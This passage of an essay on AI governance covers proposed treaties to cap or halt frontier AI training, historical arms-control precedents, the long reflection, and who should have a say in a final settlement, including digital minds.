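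No government is close to signing such an agreement, so Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, confidentially share information each year about their most important systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections before the full agreement took effect. In the final two stages, the world would solve the problems preventing safe superintelligence and then build it.

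These final stages are not in the agreement itself, which has unlimited duration and no article on when the limits should end. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their accompanying discussion:

- a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
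- a cautious, globally monitored project to do the building

They leave the details open. They also quote a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban until there was scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", but their own list leaves out public consent.

The council could raise the thresholds at any time, but either country could veto every increase. A dissatisfied member would gain little by leaving, because it would have to give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and accept that the others might still attack if it resumed development.

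### How earlier arms treaties ended

Finke addressed the lack of an ending in a July 2026 workshop paper on how an AI agreement should loosen its limits. He surveyed eight treaties or families of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. He gets a few details wrong, and the correct versions are more useful to anyone designing a second stage.

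The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers, and Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Any one country could lawfully end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but the treaty had to last at least until the end of 1936. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Finke writes that Japan gave notice after 24 years, but it was after 12.

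START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. It ran for fifteen years from 1994, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. START and its inspections continued until December 2009, although Finke's account suggests that a treaty of 2002 replaced it. Both governments wanted a new treaty, but they were still negotiating it when START expired. The successor, New START, took effect fourteen months later. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the governments used in 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. They had nothing to replace it when it ran out in 2026.

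The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, because it wanted defences against what President Bush called "rogue-state" missiles. Like a compute cap, the treaty restricted a technology that might bring a military advantage, and the stronger side withdrew once it had less to fear from the other.

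Japan left a naval treaty with an early exit date, and the United States left a treaty with no end date. Neither design could stop a major power from leaving once it had changed its mind. With a definite date, though, the other naval powers at least knew when to prepare.

### Four tests for a relaxation condition

A relaxation condition is a stated condition which, once met, loosens the limits in an agreement. Finke considers which conditions would suit a compute cap that NATO members and China had signed. He assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months and that members cannot switch off each other's chips. They would comply mostly to protect their reputations. He proposes four tests:

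1. Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to keep it from being met.
2. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
3. Sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven options:

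| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
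| Leave the condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing for a burst of development. They would also know when to lobby governments.

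The grade for an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, so a condition of no incidents would never be met. Members would have to argue about how many were acceptable, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. As Finke recognises, even a period without incidents would mostly show that AI was safe under the limits.

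A global AI project would be a clear sign of cooperation, but its members would still have to decide when it could safely proceed. If the limits on AI development could end only after a particular country joined, that country could keep them in place by refusing.

Progress in preparedness does best on the most important test, but it is hard to define. Finke uses the term to cover both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Members could let a council of experts decide whether development was safe, but they might disagree with the experts about which risks mattered. They could instead have the council check whether a list of technical problems had been solved, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, or fully explaining the concepts it uses internally.

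Practical tests are easier to write but can mislead. In one test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limits based on the first result would have done so too early.

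### The ozone treaties and a framework for AI

Since nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, Finke suggests leaving the definition to a second stage. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer and cooperate on protecting it but did not commit to specific cuts in pollution. Under this framework-convention method, governments first agree on aims and procedures, then add binding protocols as they learn more.

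The method worked quickly for ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the convention, and governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. If members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every member. No country has withdrawn from the convention or the protocol.

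Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose the same structure for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The convention would commit countries to sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. The first protocol would divide AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems. Nobody could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures.

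The protocol could begin with a small group of countries but should eventually apply to all. A council would make the main political decisions, and a scientific commission would advise it. Unlike the MIRI agreement, the proposal includes a separate mechanism for settling disputes, which could become a neutral arbiter if the major powers accepted its rulings. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest a possible protocol for global discussion of what kinds of AI people want. They argue that countries should agree to share the gains before anyone has received them, when such promises are easier to make and keep.

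A framework convention on its own might be too slow for AI. The ozone layer was thinning gradually, so two years of research without binding controls did limited damage. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore ask governments to adopt the first protocol as soon as possible and improve it later. Finke reverses the order used for ozone by applying limits from the first day and having members work out how to relax them while they are in force.

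### Finke's five years, and a deadlock

Finke recommends a five-year cap on compute. During that time the members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap and later judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

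Extraordinary events would also allow a member to leave at any time on four months' notice. Finke mainly worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, so members would still have time to respond. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, although Japan could end that treaty for everyone without giving a reason.

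Suppose the five years are nearly over and one major power rejects every set of conditions. The others want the two-year extension, but it needs agreement and that country refuses. The cap then expires on schedule. If the country accepts the extension, it can reject every set of conditions again two years later, and the cap will expire then because Finke provides for nothing after that. New START ended in much the same way. A government that expected to win an unrestricted race could end the cap just by continuing to refuse.

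Finke suggests that the next phase could begin once a chosen group of members agrees. This would stop a small country from blocking a decision, but the United States and China would almost certainly both insist on being in the group.

The MIRI agreement has the opposite problem. There, a country that wants to keep the limits has to do nothing, however safe AI becomes.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
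|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, plus a possible two |
| Who can lift the limits | A future agency | The United States and China together | The members set conditions and a new organisation judges them |
| Notice to withdraw | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Result of a deadlock | Limits continue | Limits continue | Limits expire |

A less extreme default would give both sides a reason to negotiate. For example, the cap could stay in force after a deadlock but rise at a set rate each year. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP doubled annually, it would reach about 3 × 10^25 after another five years, still less than the 10^26 that Belfield gave as the frontier in 2025. The country that wanted freedom would get it slowly, while the others kept most of their protection for a while. The members would have to set the increase cautiously, because better training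 methods would also make permitted systems more capable. Anyone who thinks one mistake could kill everybody would still reject an automatic increase.

### The case against any cap

The most obvious objection is that a long halt would delay whatever more capable AI could do for medicine, science and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this, and also expect losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought that AI able to outperform people at every task had at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. But even a large risk would justify this agreement only if the agreement reduced the total danger, including any new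 risk of war over a suspected data centre.

Some critics think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. If so, a strict cap might prevent people from building the tools they need most. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, and that nobody could safely trust a more capable system whose alignment was in doubt. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has studied such systems yet.

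Surveillance of chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and remain under the control of a few people. The surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement took effect, whatever happened later.

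Other critics would prefer to wait until AI is clearly dangerous, or to rely on better defences. Defences might arrive too late against something like an engineered virus. Waiting also makes a cap harder to enforce, because once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control what people use it for as well as what they train. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously that capable, and they designed the agreement on that basis.

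Computation is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. Finke thinks a treaty could in principle restrict dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help. Such a rule would target the risk itself, so it would not need a relaxation condition. But he calls this an unsolved problem, and favours limits that are easier to verify, combined with relaxation conditions.

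I think these objections are much stronger against a halt of several decades than against a five-year cap. Scher and colleagues themselves say five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

### The case for a permanent ban

Some people think nobody should ever build the most capable kinds of AI. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre as an example. A ban with no conditions for relaxing it would avoid several of the problems above. Companies would have no official test to pass on paper and no expiry date to prepare for, and a government could not end the limits by sabotaging negotiations over the second stage.

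Even a permanent ban could be ended, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the members of any treaty end it if they all consent. One member alone usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but the conditions are strict. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be that a country outside the treaty was about to overtake the members.

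The main drawback is that a single government could keep the ban in force long after researchers had solved the safety problems, perhaps because it feared losing influence in a world with superintelligence. Governments that expect large benefits from AI would also be less willing to sign.

A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning superintelligence until every member agreed otherwise and temporarily capping less capable systems. If negotiations over the cap failed and it expired, building superintelligence would still be illegal. Miotti's draft works roughly like this, though perhaps unintentionally. The ban would be much harder to enforce without the cap, because inspectors could no longer use the size of a training run to decide which projects to stop.

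## The long reflection and the case for delaying final decisions

The draft agreements to halt or cap AI would give people time to make it safe. Some philosophers would delay certain decisions even if safe AI already existed, because people may not yet know what to use it for. Their best-known proposal is the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. It would be a two-stage settlement, and the interim stage might last for centuries.

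### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill described the long reflection in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He argued that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making moral errors that their descendants will find appalling. He imagined a world that had cut the risk of extinction almost to zero, where perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is worth pursuing before anyone settled other star systems. Because humanity might last for billions of years, he compared this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

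In a second interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested a million years for the long reflection. He thought AI could help by doing moral philosophy and offering arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it.

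In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk and keep it low, then reflect, and only then pursue its full potential. Existential risks are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He compared the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity. In passages collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), Ord guesses that the reflection would be worth centuries or more. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. People would need enough confidence in the general direction of each irreversible step before taking it, but not a complete moral theory.

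In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described how such a society might work. He wanted many different cultures, with fairly free migration so that people's moves would show which societies they preferred. He also wanted to stop any one country from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting each country's population. These aims conflict, since the most attractive country would reach its limit and have to close its borders.

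MacAskill now prefers a broader idea he calls viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. More precisely, a viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Nobody can measure this, so his provisional list of conditions is more useful. It includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and collective decisions in which better arguments win over time.

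MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians aim for a fixed ideal, but past utopias tend to look dystopian to later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this would be inadequate during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems would arrive together and people would face choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. He no longer assumes that it must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

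### The premises

The argument for waiting has four main premises:

1. People are deeply uncertain about what is valuable, and have often been confident and wrong.
2. The stakes are very large, because a civilisation that spread to other stars could contain vastly more lives than have existed so far.
3. Some choices, such as how to divide up other star systems, may be impossible to reverse.
4. Waiting costs little compared with what people could gain from a better decision.

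The case for delay also needs a fifth assumption, that people would decide better after waiting. MacAskill acknowledges that his case depends on people being able to make at least some progress in moral philosophy.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts that the argument is as useful as it looks. He reasons that if thoughtful, open-minded people control the future, they will probably already have avoided most terrible outcomes. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return before any reflection begins. Gloor still sees some value in waiting, since later generations will know more. But if he is right, the terms that keep careless or cruel people from taking control matter more than the length of the reflection.

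### What a thousand years would cost

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that people could still affect about 20 billion galaxies if they could travel at the speed of light. About three of these become unreachable each year. By volume, the reachable region shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year.

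The following simple model compares this loss with the benefit of a better decision. Let *p* be the chance of a good permanent outcome without waiting, *g* the increase in that chance from waiting, and *L* the share of the future's value that waiting destroys. If a bad outcome is worth nothing, waiting is better when

(*p* + *g*)(1 − *L*) > *p*, which means *L* < *g* / (*p* + *g*).

Suppose waiting cuts the chance of a bad permanent outcome by one percentage point, so *g* is 0.01. Since *p* + *g* cannot exceed 1, waiting is worthwhile whenever it loses less than 1 per cent of the future. Waiting a thousand years would put 0.00002 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach, so the reduction in risk is worth at least 50,000 times as much as the lost galaxies.

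| Delay | Share of reachable universe lost | Improvement that would always repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 million years | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 1 in 5 |

Bostrom (2003) had already made a similar argument. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying settlement of the local supercluster of galaxies by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. He reached this conclusion even though he estimated that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

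Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. His figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that a different model would need a new analysis.

Losing galaxies is probably the smallest drawback of waiting, and danger during the wait could easily matter more. A 1 in 100,000 chance of permanent catastrophe each year would add up to about 1 per cent over a thousand years and could cancel the whole improvement. Stocker reports in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that Ord puts the risk in the twenty-first century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. This is why MacAskill and Ord want humanity to become safe before it starts to reflect.

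The result also depends on treating benefits as equally valuable whenever they occur. If a benefit lost 1 per cent of its value for each year of delay, it would lose more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand years. Even a rate of about 0.001 per cent a year could cancel the one-point improvement. Philosophers often reject such discounting because it treats people as less important merely for living later, but anyone who accepts it should not wait a thousand years.

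Nobody knows whether a thousand years of reflection would improve the outcome by one percentage point. An improvement of only one part in five million would make up for the galaxies lost during the delay, but people could also become less wise while they waited, in which case delay would be a mistake even if no galaxies were lost.

### How much people alive now count

In his early calculation, Bostrom gave full weight to people who might never exist. He also considered a "person-affecting" view, which counts mainly people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view speed matters much more, because people alive today may die before they can benefit.

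Bostrom (2026) works out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what this view would imply for AI. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

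Waiting could also make the launch of advanced AI safer. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. People alive now would not benefit from a delay of a thousand years, because they would all die before it ended.

Many people care about both present and future generations. In the simple model above, suppose that benefits to people now living make up a certain share of everything at stake, and that a thousand-year wait would eliminate those benefits. If the chance of a good outcome started at 50 per cent or more, raising it by one percentage point would no longer justify the wait once that share exceeded 1 to 2 per cent, depending on the starting chance. The result therefore depends far more on how much weight living people receive than on how fast galaxies recede.

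Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader worried that people would quote the paper to justify going faster. Bostrom replied that the view might be one part of a more complex and plausible view, and that its implications were worth working out.

However, the long reflection need not deprive living people of better medicine. MacAskill's version assumes much more advanced technology than exists today, and Ord expects progress to continue in most fields. People could cure diseases now and still postpone the settlement of other galaxies. Bostrom's figures are therefore mainly an argument against a long halt to AI development, such as the one MIRI proposes. They apply to the long reflection only where a benefit is hard to reverse. Stocker gives the example of greatly extending human lifespans,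 which is the kind of change people are meant to think about first.

### Explicitly temporary commitments

MacAskill has also proposed a much more modest kind of delay. In Forethought's 2025 essay on improving the long-term future, he recommends sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions, so that they end after a period such as 20 years unless reauthorised. Thomas Jefferson went further, telling James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation.

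MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most useful when people do not yet know enough to choose well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and the governance of a project to build AGI.

He suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would bring the review forward if AI progress sped up. Suppose a law lasted for 20 times the amount of computation that the world's AI systems performed in its first year. If yearly computation doubled every year, the law would expire during the fifth year. However, the companies that owned the most chips could influence the date, and inspectors would have to measure chip use accurately.

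A sunset clause demands much less than a long reflection. People only have to decide again by a certain date, and they do not have to agree about ethics or stop anything for centuries. Sunset clauses are best for powers and privileges, because people regain options when a law that gives a government special powers expires. Bans on irreversible acts should stay in force until people agree to lift them, because if a ban on settling other star systems expired, a company could launch a spacecraft that nobody could call back.

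### Central control and stagnation

The economist Robin Hanson objects that the long reflection would need an actual world government. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson (2021) points out that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices about technology, work and family life rather than a single dramatic decision. Over a few decades, these choices add up until they are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic.

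Ord wants a much lighter system. In passages that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a world government could become totalitarian or lock in bad values, and he proposes only the binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. MichaelA adds that the long reflection would have to prevent only acts that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes, not every act with lasting effects.

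This reply works if people can identify such acts in advance. A launch to another star is easy to recognise, but a gradual change in how people raise children or use AI advisers may become irreversible before anyone notices. A narrow long reflection would miss much of this change, and one broad enough to catch it would need the controls that Hanson fears. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. MacAskill now proposes something similar with temporary commitments, so they still disagree mainly about a pause of many centuries.

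Hanson also thinks the pause could become permanent. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block the second stage forever. Stagnation might make people worse at thinking, too. Engineers and traders soon discover some of their mistakes, whereas philosophers in a very secure society could hold popular but false beliefs for centuries.

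Ord answers the worry about stagnation by saying that most science, art and business would carry on during the reflection. MacAskill's suggestion that the reflection might be short is a stronger reply, since a society cannot stagnate much in ten years. Stocker also suggests it might be short, roughly estimating that all human thinking so far amounts to about 10^36 computations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. If computation can settle moral questions, the answers might come very quickly. But Stocker adds that somebody would first have to build the computer, and humanity could commit itself to a bad future in the meantime. People would also have to decide whether to trust the computer's conclusions.

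### Whether people would agree at the end

MacAskill originally hoped that the long reflection would produce a shared goal for civilisation. He argued that if some moral view is correct, well-informed people with enough time should converge on it. If they did not converge, he would become more doubtful that a correct answer existed.

Stocker expects no such convergence. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some good ways of life are incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have coexisted for two thousand years without anyone reconciling them. Even within ancient Greece, Athens offered wide political participation and personal freedom, while Sparta demanded military service and discipline. Stocker also doubts that philosophers do their best work when isolated from practical problems. Aristotle's society encouraged him to defend slavery, but the pressures of the time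 also helped him and Thucydides write works of lasting value.

If people continue to disagree, MacAskill suggests that different parts of civilisation could pursue different goals, with some devoted to art and human flourishing and others to pure bliss. He has also considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but worried that many people would miss the correct moral view if there was one.

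A compromise would keep the second stage worthwhile even if people's values did not converge. But it also weakens the case for a very long wait. If people are going to divide resources between rival values, they may need only enough time to correct factual errors and agree on fair shares. South Africa's assembly, for example, adopted a constitution without first resolving the country's moral disagreements.

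### Defectors and the danger of locking in the delay

One group could ruin a long reflection by refusing to wait. Stocker argues that if the first explorers of the galaxy could gain a great deal, breaking the agreement to wait would be in a group's self-interest. If others expect somebody to break it, waiting becomes less valuable to them, and they have a reason to move first. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop this. Space travel makes the problem worse, because a ship that leaves first at close to the speed of light may be impossible to catch.

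MichaelA admits that nobody has a detailed solution, but points out that humanity would already have had to control similar dangers to become safe enough to begin the reflection. This is a reason to expect a long reflection to survive if it starts, but not to expect it to start.

MacAskill is more hopeful about a shorter slowdown. In Forethought's essay he argues that an economy doubling every six months would threaten the people already in power, so both American and Chinese leaders would probably want to avoid it. An agreement to share the gains could also serve the stronger side's interests, since a guaranteed 80 per cent of very large gains is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. He concedes that laws to slow improvements in AI software would be hard to enforce. His argument is reasonable for a few governments over a few years, but much less convincing for every group on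 Earth over many centuries.

Ord recognises that preventing irreversible acts is itself a form of lock-in, but he defends it as a small restriction that prevents much larger ones. He would avoid making even this restriction absolute. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord suggests delaying dangerous options or requiring a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do for amendments.

Stocker thinks the damage would come earlier. Making humanity safe from nuclear war might require a global government, and making people wise enough to reflect well might require altering their minds. The long reflection was supposed to examine both of these decisions. Ord's minimal rules would reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that they would make the world safe enough.

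A supermajority requirement also gives a minority the veto that worries Hanson. One solution would be to lower the requirement over time. For example, settling other star systems could need 80 per cent of the votes at first and five points fewer each century, until a simple majority was enough after 600 years. By Ord's figures, waiting that long would cut off only about 0.000012 per cent of the reachable universe. A minority could then delay the decision but not block it forever. Everyone would first have to agree on who could vote.

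## Who would have a say in a final settlement

A constituent is a person, state or other being with a right to a say in the final settlement. Deciding who the constituents are would be harder for an AI settlement than it was for South Africa, where the adult population elected the Constitutional Assembly. An AI settlement would affect people in countries that never signed it, people not yet born, and animals. It might also affect digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and have their own interests.

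### The boundary problem

A group cannot settle its own membership by voting alone, because somebody must first choose who votes, and putting that choice to a vote would raise the same question again. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, observes that a democracy with boundaries apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down".

The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it. Arrhenius disagrees in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), but shows how serious the problem is in practice. A referendum in Northern Ireland, or in the whole United Kingdom, could approve the present border with the Irish Republic. Even if nationalists and unionists were all committed democrats, Irish nationalists would reject both results because the border itself had determined who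 could vote.

Philosophers have proposed two main answers to who should have a say in a decision: everyone whose interests it affects (the all-affected principle), or everyone who has to live under the resulting rules (the all-subjected principle).

Arrhenius supports the all-affected principle with an imaginary referendum in which Americans choose where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test above Nevada would harm only Americans, while fallout from one near the southern border would harm only Mexicans. The Americans vote for the border site. The vote is fair if existing states define the electorate, but unfair under the all-affected principle, because the Mexicans it would harm had no vote.

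Whelan objects that this principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that it is an ideal for judging institutions and need not serve as an everyday procedure. The objection is also weaker here than for ordinary laws, since a final settlement on AI would affect the whole world and could use a single worldwide electorate.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until the voters have made it. The philosopher Robert Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean everyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

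Miller doubts that having something at stake is enough to earn a vote. Job applicants have a lot at stake in who gets the job, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand only fair consideration. He finds the all-subjected principle more convincing because laws shape people's whole lives, and a vote gives them some protection against domination.

Goodin answers that the all-subjected principle is nearly as broad, since governments already outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur. Miller does not count such remote threats as subjection. He adds that a government whose laws reach too far can narrow them instead of widening the electorate. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) later worked out the most credible version of the principle in *Enfranchising all subjected* and found that it still had faults.

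### Outsiders, future people, animals and digital minds

| | Would the settlement affect them? | Would they have to live under its rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of non-member states | Yes | Partly, or completely if the members came to govern the world |
| Future people | Yes, above all if it caused lock-in | Yes, once they exist |
| Animals | Yes | Yes, though they cannot understand or obey laws |
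| Digital minds | Yes, if they have interests | Yes |

Citizens of non-member states have a strong claim on either principle. MacAskill's draft treaty would cut off AI trade with countries that broke the training limit, and the MIRI agreement would let members attack facilities in countries that had never signed. Miller's alternative of narrowing the rules would not work for these limits, because a ban on dangerous training would be pointless if outsiders were exempt. It could work for other matters, as in MacAskill's promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, but outsiders without votes would have to trust the members to keep that promise.

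Future people could be the most affected, but they cannot vote, and the settlement will partly determine which of them exist. Representing them in proportion to their numbers would not help, because they could outnumber the living so heavily that whoever voted for them would control the outcome.

Miller's distinction between a vote and fair consideration applies well to animals, which cannot vote either. People know enough about what hurts animals to take their interests into account.

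Digital minds might be able to take part themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma has to follow legal and social rules but cannot vote or own property, and her developer prevents her from forming political opinions because they might annoy customers. The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who is subject to the rules, would include Emma as clearly as any human adult.

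Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that political standing does not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most philosophers who write about the standing of AI focus on sentience. The paper instead uses John Rawls's account, in which a person is anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. An AI with no feelings could in principle have both capacities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think present systems have them, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They tentatively conclude that an AI with both capacities would be a person with valid claims on others, though its claims would differ from a human's. For example, it may be unclear whether a copied AI is still one individual.

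The median forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts, was that half of citizens would want basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 per cent would want further civil rights for them. If that is right, an all-human electorate would probably refuse to give digital minds a vote.

### Fixed and weighted national votes

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country in an AGI project to have a fixed share of the votes, based roughly on its population. They reject one vote per country because a state with 3.4 million people would then have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighted votes would also make the project easier for the United States to accept.

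The proposal is to fix voting weights because AGI could make very rapid population growth possible. A country could create digital citizens, or use artificial wombs and have robots raise the children. If every citizen had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control of the project.

Suppose country A has 60 million voters and country B has 40 million. Country B starts adding digital citizens and doubles its electorate every year, while A's stays the same.

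| Year | B's voters (millions) | B's share if everyone has one vote | Weight of an A citizen's vote if national shares are fixed (B citizen = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 1 |
| 1 | 80 | 57% | 2 |
| 2 | 160 | 73% | 4 |
| 3 | 320 | 84% | 8 |
| 4 | 640 | 91% | 16 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 96% | 32 |

If each citizen had one vote, B would have a majority after about seven months and could pass a two-thirds threshold within two years. Fixed shares would keep B at 40 per cent of the vote, but by the fifth year a citizen of A would have 32 times as much voting power as a citizen of B, and that ratio would keep doubling. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension and treat such difficulties as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

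A compromise would be to recount populations regularly but limit how fast any country's count could rise. With a limit of 2 per cent a year, B would need about 21 years to reach a majority. That would leave time for a second stage, though most of B's digital citizens would not count in the meantime.

Fixed national shares also do not address population growth inside a country. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note pointed out that the fastest-growing faction could take over a democracy from within. After five years, B's original 40 million voters would make up only 3 per cent of its electorate, and the digital citizens would control B's 40 per cent share of the project.

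*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) instead proposes weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Under fixed national shares, a small country would have no more influence over a decision that could destroy it than over a routine budget. But weighting votes this way would require somebody to judge how much each decision affected each person, and that judgement could be as contentious as the decision itself.

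### Voters who can copy themselves

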